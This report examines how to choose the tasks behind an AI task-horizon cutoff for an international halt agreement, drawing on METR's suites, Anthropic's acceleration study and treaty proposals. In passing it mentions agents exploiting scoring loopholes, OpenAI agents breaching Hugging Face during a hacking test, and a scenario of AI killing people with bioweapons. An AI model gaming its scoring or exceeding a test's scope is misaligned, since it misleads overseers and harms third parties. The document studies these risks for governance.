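# Choosing the tasks behind an AI task-horizon cutoff in an international halt agreement

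## What a task-horizon cutoff is and how the tasks enter the number

A task horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. An agent is an AI model together with the tools and software that let it act over many steps. An agent with a 50% task horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method.

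In a halt agreement, states promise to stop specified AI training once an agreed condition holds. With a task-horizon cutoff, that condition would be that some agent's horizon has passed a stated value. Much of the idea's appeal is that negotiators can understand hours of skilled work without knowing how training works. But a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. The same agent can have a horizon of hours on one set of tasks and minutes on another, so agreeing on "eight hours" settles very little until the states also agree on the tasks.

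### How METR calculates a horizon

Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as human time rises. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

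For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + 2.718^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, or how fast the agent's odds of success fall each time t doubles. The fitting program finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ is the logistic function, and don't state the base of the logarithm. Base 2 makes β a rate per doubling, and another base would rescale β but not change h.

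An agent with h = 4 hours and, for illustration, β = 0.6 has p = 50% on a four-hour task. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and p = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is +1.2 and p = 1 / (1 + 3.32), or 23%. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a "four-hour horizon" fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of sixteen-hour ones.

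The same curve gives this agent an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The real models in the paper were similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A drafter who wants the cutoff to describe dependable work would therefore have to write a much smaller number for the same agent. METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limits by one of its main authors, adds that the 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than any suite has.

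The formula also treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. It therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. This is mostly reassuring for a cutoff of several hours or more, which is well above the range where the curve flattens.

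### Two misreadings

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a treaty clause that counted an agent's hours of unattended running would measure something else. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes its figures. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work between them. By late 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, while METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

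A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do all work that takes a person two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and even among those, success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success is similarly uneven on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours in October 2026. By kind of work, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

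### Where the tasks enter the number

The figure depends most on the domain, the kind of work the tasks come from. When METR applied its method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons on visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a four-hour software horizon corresponds to about two and a half to six minutes of visual computer use.

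The curve can be fitted reliably only if the tasks cover a suitable range of lengths. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks an agent can solve and some it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The original 170 tasks ran from one second to thirty hours but were unevenly spread. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. When tasks are this sparse, choices in the analysis also start to matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

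METR has tried to keep ahead of improving models by adding tasks. Its second collection, TH1.1, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for the same models, the results were somewhat different, though it had also changed the software that runs the tests, so the tasks may not explain the whole shift. Even with the added tasks, METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. Its November 2026 collection adds tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents that update, and the rest of its title calls those capabilities harder to measure.

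Task weighting is a less visible choice that also affects the horizon. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as four tasks instead of sixteen, which keeps one large family from dominating the fit. Under a different weighting rule, an agent that was especially good at that family would get a different horizon from the same results.

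The curve is based only on passes and failures, so somebody has to choose a pass mark for each task that yields a graded score. On HCAST, a suite of software tasks, METR uses the target it gave to the people it timed. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, it uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A higher mark would turn some passes into failures and shorten the horizon. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent exploited a scoring loophole instead of doing the task, and rescore them. All of this scoring is automatic, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring, which is based on whether the work is usable as a whole.

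The horizon also depends on who was timed. METR's professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience, but they started each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR also had outside contractors fix issues in its own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but fell short of what the maintainers' times would predict. If a job takes a contractor five hours and a maintainer thirty minutes, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts has a horizon of five hours if the agreement uses contractors' times, or thirty minutes if it uses maintainers' times.

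The method of averaging human times also matters, though less. METR uses the geometric mean of successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR estimates that ordinary averages would lengthen its task times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, although an attempt abandoned after six hours gives some evidence of how long the task takes. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

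Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the graph rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample was not tiny in hours (over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours), but most of those people had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR also reported in its January note that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. This is a bigger problem for a treaty, because a cutoff of many hours or several days would fall among those tasks.

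METR replies to much of this that it cares more about the trend than about any single figure. If a task is easier for agents than its human time suggests, it raises every model's measured horizon alike, so the growth rate stays the same. The evidence mostly supports this. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the best horizon doubles, changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend still depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with estimated human times, against 143 days on METR's own tasks.

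This is a decent defence for forecasting, but it does little for a cutoff, which depends on the length of the time horizon rather than its growth rate. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, a factor of 2.3 equals about eight months of progress.

### What halt proposals use instead

Most proposals for international limits on AI regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents one such agreement, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.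 Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would use compute only to select which models to examine. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would face audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to pause its development.

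MIRI concedes that limiting capability directly would be ideal, but nobody knows what a model can do until after its training, and "by then it might be too late." By contrast, a developer can count a training run's operations in advance, and inspectors can look for the chips, which are expensive physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues add that capability testing is an immature science, in which a change of prompt can change the result. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

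The reply is that compute does not track capability for long. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, on an estimate that Scher and colleagues themselves use. At that rate, a run at MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 operations would, in a little over four years, match what takes 10^24 today. Single inventions can bring faster gains. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own. To deal with this, MIRI would restrict research into better algorithms, confine monitored runs to approved methods, and revise the thresholds as needed. These controls are burdensome, and the starting threshold is uncertain anyway. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collect from other proposals span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

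A horizon cutoff would keep its meaning as algorithms improve, because it measures what agents can do. It could still stop only the next training run, not the one that crossed the line, so states would have to set it some distance below the capability they fear. One doubling would be too small a margin. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The published figures also cover only public models, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

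The question became more practical in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Anthropic has its own capability threshold, but 80,000 Hours describes it in terms of research speed, as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

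Neither treaty proposal sets a task-horizon cutoff, so for now the cutoff is a design idea. Scher and colleagues cite METR's horizon work as evidence of what agents can do, but the numerical limits they describe are on operations and chips. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes add other metrics to the compute threshold, which could include a horizon, but they don't give a figure for one.

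## Deciding which danger the cutoff should warn of

A drafter has to choose the danger first, because it determines which tasks to measure. An agent that can repair AI training code may be useless to someone growing a virus, so a cutoff based on software repair would give very little warning of biological danger. The candidate dangers are automated AI research, cyber attacks that agents carry out on their own, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the replacement of human work across the economy.

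### AI that automates AI research

An AI company can use its current model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The next model is better at this work and does more of it, so its own successor arrives sooner. In the full version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI designs its successors without people. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The harm would come from the models' other abilities. Dangerous ones would arrive sooner, and, as Rodriguez points out in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, each round would leave less time to check a new model before it helps build the next. A halt on training suits this danger unusually well because the loop depends on training new models.

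The tasks that would give early warning of AI speeding up AI research are parts of an AI researcher's ordinary work, such as debugging training code, making a program run faster on the same chips, or running an experiment someone else has designed. METR's suites already contain such tasks, so this danger has a more readily available measure than any other on the list. Kinniment and colleagues present their November measurements as evidence about the acceleration of AI research.

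These tasks are a much weaker test of whether an agent can choose which question is worth a month of computing time, or notice that a surprising result is a bug. A 50% success rate can also miss useful help. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some very good leads to colleagues' habit of giving Claude ten ideas and keeping whichever works. An agent whose ideas fail nine times in ten would look weak on a 50% horizon, but could still speed up research if people can spot the good idea with little effort.

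### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

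The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, including some it couldn't publish, METR judges that progress is now about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

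This result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The newsletter thezvi notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. States that tested only released models would therefore have had a weaker and later signal.

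The doubling is uncertain, as METR's alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-off jump from a much larger training run. Rodriguez calls this the strongest pushback she has seen. She also cites a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that survived redaction.

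The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

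In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to answer self-report surveys like these accurately. Output counts can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have offered a different explanation. In their analysis, which Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, much of the speed-up seems to come from faster spending and other inputs, though they don't settle what share AI contributed. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because money also buys experiments, data and staff. Changes in method can steepen the trend too. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)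 found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk showing other developers how to achieve it. The same conflict between secrecy and verification would arise under a halt agreement, where the inspectors might work for a rival state.

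The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. METR lists this focus among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It might also have underestimated it, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. For example, growth in mathematics scores has barely sped up, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

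### What the study implies for the cutoff

The acceleration began around October 2025. The best public horizon rose from just over two hours in August, with GPT-5, to nearly five hours in November, with Claude Opus 4.5. To take effect before the acceleration, a cutoff would have had to be about two hours or less on METR's software tasks, or about one hour with a safety margin of one doubling.

That estimate assumes AI caused the acceleration from the start, which METR doubts. If AI's contribution became important only in 2026, a higher cutoff might have been early enough. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out in February of that year. If Imas and Garicano are right that inputs explain much of the acceleration, the horizon at the turning point is weaker evidence about the loop, and limits on compute or spending would act on the cause more directly.

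On any of these readings, a cutoff written now is too late to warn of the first doubling, but it could still warn of the next stage, in which agents carry out research without people directing them. METR found that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates this to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. If so, a cutoff that gives states a year's notice of full automation would have to take effect around the end of 2026. One company's internal ratings are a weak basis for predicting a date, but some forecasts have been too low.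 The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A horizon on research tasks should still give earlier warning than the pace of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in the course of estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument runs in three steps:

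1. Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total means four units. Compute growth has not sped up and still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three, or three times as many as before. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.
2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. In a simple economic model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
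3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff report.

In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' effective labour, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about 20%. That change would be hard to see in a year of benchmark scores. Tests of research work could detect it sooner, because the agents behind it would already be completing a good deal of that work.

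### The slowest skill or the fastest

Which research tasks should the horizon use, when agents are good at some and poor at others? One answer is to use whatever they do worst. Full automation needs every skill that the job needs, so it waits for the last one that AI lacks. A standard formula shows how the remaining human work limits the gain. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, then

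overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do 90% of the work 100 times faster but people still have to do the other 10%, research as a whole speeds up about 9 times and still can't run without people. If that 10% includes judging unclear results or operating visual software, the timing of full automation depends on agents' horizons in those domains, however good the agents are at coding. A drafter who accepts this would measure horizons in the necessary domain where agents are progressing most slowly, to avoid halting training while people still limit the pace of research.

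Computing power could also be a bottleneck. The strong version of this view is that faster research labour makes little difference unless compute for experiments also grows faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out this version, because labour sped up and compute growth did not. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a constraint later. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

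Waiting for the slowest skill is risky because the danger begins long before full automation. In the formula above, agents that do only half the work 100 times faster make research almost twice as fast. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its May review, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but thought the report's evidence inadequate to show it. The autumn study then found a probable twofold acceleration while people still directed the work.

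For a warning, this favours the fastest relevant domain. A domain is relevant only if it takes up enough of researchers' time, because a skill that fills 2% of that time can't speed research up by more than about 2%, even if agents do it instantly. Coding and running experiments take up enough of the work to count. The slowest domain is still useful for estimating when people will no longer be involved in research at all, but a cutoff based on it would come after most of the acceleration had happened.

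Measuring the fastest domain raises the risk of stopping too early. If compute becomes a constraint soon, states would have halted useful work to prevent a modest acceleration. But Davidson, who is unsure whether a runaway loop will occur, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one, and doesn't think society could handle that. Stopping too early is also easier to correct, because states can lift a halt but can't recall models that already exist.

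### How Anthropic moved from hours to pace

Anthropic has used a threshold in hours before. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to capability, used software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as a checkpoint. Anyone with access to a model and suitable tasks could test for it. But in the six months from August 2025, the best public horizon rose from near the bottom of that band to well past the top. Anthropic also reported that its tests of AI-research ability were all close to saturation, the point at which models solve so much of a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. Both are good reasons to abandon a fixed band of hours, whichever mattered more to the company.

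The policy in force since July 2026 uses the pace of progress instead. In Cotra's summary, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research. This tracks the danger much more closely than a range of task lengths in hours. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development, by the time a model crosses the threshold.

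The new threshold has proved hard to apply. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026): its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic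 said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold.

Moving from "below two" to "crossed" took about three months and a good deal of confidential data. A state that suspected another of passing such a threshold would lack the data and probably the time. Inspectors could measure a task horizon with access to the model alone, which is an advantage of a cutoff set in hours over one set by pace. Agents outgrew Anthropic's band within half a year, so a halt agreement would need tasks that last longer to keep that advantage.

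### Autonomous cyber attack

In a cyberattack by an AI agent, the harm comes directly from the agent's work. The agent finds a flaw in a system, writes code to exploit it, moves through the network and steals or destroys something, without a skilled person at each step. The number of skilled attackers then no longer limits the number of attacks. AI systems have already done some of this. Rodriguez reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

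The early signs would come from tasks in which an agent finds unknown flaws in real software or takes over a simulated network from start to finish. Exercises on a single planted flaw would show progress sooner, but they leave out much of what makes an attack succeed. Even good simulations tend to lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so they can make agents look more dangerous than they are.

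A 50% horizon errs in the opposite direction, because an attacker who can try many targets doesn't need to succeed half the time. If an agent has a 5% chance against each of 50 targets, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. On the curve with β = 0.6 used earlier, an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon has a 5% chance of completing a task of about 120 hours. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that lacks some skill will fail on every target that requires it. Still, a cutoff for this danger should use a much lower success rate than 50%, or a much shorter horizon.

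A halt is also a less suitable remedy for hacking, because stopping the next training run would do nothing about attacks with existing models. Limiting who may use a model's hacking skills and speeding up repair of the flaws it finds would address those attacks more directly.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A person with harmful intentions but little training could ask a model how to make a pathogen or a poison, and the model could fill the gaps in their knowledge. The person would still have to get the materials and do the laboratory work. The danger depends on how much further they get with the model than without it, which a task horizon doesn't measure. One correct answer about why a culture keeps dying might save a novice months, but it would count as a one-minute task on a horizon scale because an expert could give it in a minute.

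More useful tests would ask models to find the fault in a failed experiment or to plan a procedure around missing equipment, with specialists judging the answers. Written tests like these still miss the manual skill that laboratory work requires, which is one reason Luca Righetti warns, as cited earlier, that a model that passes a test is not necessarily dangerous. The closest measure of the danger is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI help. States also couldn't publish the most realistic tasks without revealing part of a dangerous procedure. If they kept those tasks secret, other parties would have to trust results from tasks they had never seen.

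An AI that used such weapons on its own initiative would be a different case. In the darker ending of AI 2027, a well-known scenario, AI speeds up its own development, and superintelligent AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons by 2030. On that path, a cutoff based on AI-research tasks would be reached much earlier than one based on any biology test. It would do nothing about a novice using an existing model, so that risk needs a separate test of how much models help novices.

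### Broad replacement of human work

Agents could become cheaper than people at most jobs, leading employers to stop hiring and workers to lose income and bargaining power. To warn of this, a task suite would need a fair sample of paid work, including keeping accounts, handling customer complaints, working on contracts, scheduling, and using ordinary office software. Software engineering is one occupation among many, and it produces an unusually large amount of work that can be checked automatically.

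The bottleneck argument is much stronger when the danger is that AI will replace workers. An agent that manages nine of a job's ten duties may help the person who holds the job without replacing them. An agent that handles each duty correctly 90% of the time, with independent failures, gets through all ten only 35% of the time. The much shorter horizons for visual computer use are therefore more informative about replacement than the best coding result. A drafter worried mainly about this danger should look at the slowest duties that employers can't easily separate from the rest of a job.

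Even a representative task suite would leave out physical work, legal duties that only a person may perform, and customers who insist on dealing with a person. It would also not account for employers reorganising jobs around what agents can do, which could make replacement happen sooner. The timing also depends on prices and on how fast firms change, which a capability test does not measure. Firms could keep installing existing models for years after a halt on training, so an agreement aimed at this danger would also need rules on deployment.

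## Software and machine-learning research suites such as HCAST and RE-Bench

METR's tasks are the obvious candidates for a cutoff meant to warn of automated AI research. They resemble the day-to-day work of an AI company, and METR has used them to measure models released as far back as 2019. The first collection, TH1, has 170 tasks from three suites: 66 from SWAA, 97 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench.

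### The three suites

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take a software developer one to thirty seconds. In one three-second task, the agent must pick the shell script, a file of commands for the computer to run, from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". Each answer is scored as right or wrong. Kwa and colleagues timed 249 human attempts at SWAA tasks, of which 236 succeeded. METR wrote the suite to put early models on the same scale as later ones. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so longer tasks would have been almost useless for measuring it.

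SWAA hardly matters for a cutoff of several hours. On a curve with β = 0.6, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a 99.5% chance of completing a thirty-second task, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon does barely better. The suite does affect the historical trend somewhat. When Kwa and colleagues left it out, they found that horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than they had estimated for 2019–2025 using the full collection.

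HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the evidence near any plausible cutoff. Its tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between one minute and thirty hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent works out the rules for converting one data format into another from example files, then writes a program that applies them. Automatic checks score the result.

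RE-Bench contains seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. In one of them, somebody has scrambled a language model's table of word representations, and the agent has to restore as much of the model's original performance as it can. Problems like this have no fixed end point. People work for about eight hours, and their score depends on how far they get. METR therefore counts every problem as an eight-hour task, and an agent passes if it reaches the average human score. This makes the suite a good check on agents at around eight hours, but it can't show how success changes with task length.

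People found HCAST and RE-Bench much harder than SWAA. Of 558 timed attempts at the two suites, only 286 succeeded, although METR had hired skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so it relied on its researchers' estimates.

Kwa and colleagues also describe what tasks of different lengths involve in practice, which helps in choosing a cutoff in hours. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour. Eight-hour tasks are valuable projects in their own right. In one of them, the agent must speed up a program for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of 30, rewriting parts of it for graphics chips while preserving all its functions.

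### Why METR chose this domain

METR wanted to measure how well AI can act on its own, because an AI that can carry out long, complex projects could do serious damage. Many developers had also promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities, and they needed measurements that would stay useful over time. METR chose tasks that test the skills needed for research and software engineering.

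Existing benchmarks were a poor basis for measuring time horizons. Kwa and colleagues complain that many of them consist of artificial tasks and saturate quickly. The creators of some benchmarks also discarded questions that the best models could already answer. A horizon measured on the remaining questions would be too short, because the filtering favors tasks that AI does badly compared with people.

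Software work is also convenient to test because an agent can do the whole job on a computer and another program can check the result. METR runs each agent six times on each task, for a total of about a thousand runs. The process, including the review for cheating, usually takes at least one to two weeks, which would be workable for an inspection regime. Since January 2026 METR has used Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so other countries could run the same software. They would still need METR's private tasks, which METR runs only where the company hosting the model keeps no data.

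The measurements seem to capture abilities that matter for research. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early more often (16 runs, against 8 for GPT-4). Recovering from mistakes is a large part of any long project, so it makes sense that horizons grew as models improved at it.

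Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's tasks therefore come from a domain in which companies can train agents most easily, and a software horizon will tend to be longer than horizons in other domains. This is acceptable for a drafter worried about AI research, because coding and experiments are a large part of that work. But a long software horizon is not a good reason to assume that agents are equally capable at office work.

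### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite, from TH1 to TH1.1, is a good test of how much the choice of tasks matters, because the domain and the basic method stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. Most of the tasks it updated or removed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. METR also revised its estimate of how long a human would take on 26 of the updated tasks. Only about 100 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were unchanged from TH1.

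METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives seven of them, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
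| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

These January figures predate the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Most of the new estimates lie well inside the old intervals, so METR could fairly describe the two collections as consistent. Agreement within those intervals would be less useful for a treaty, which must specify the day the duty to stop begins.

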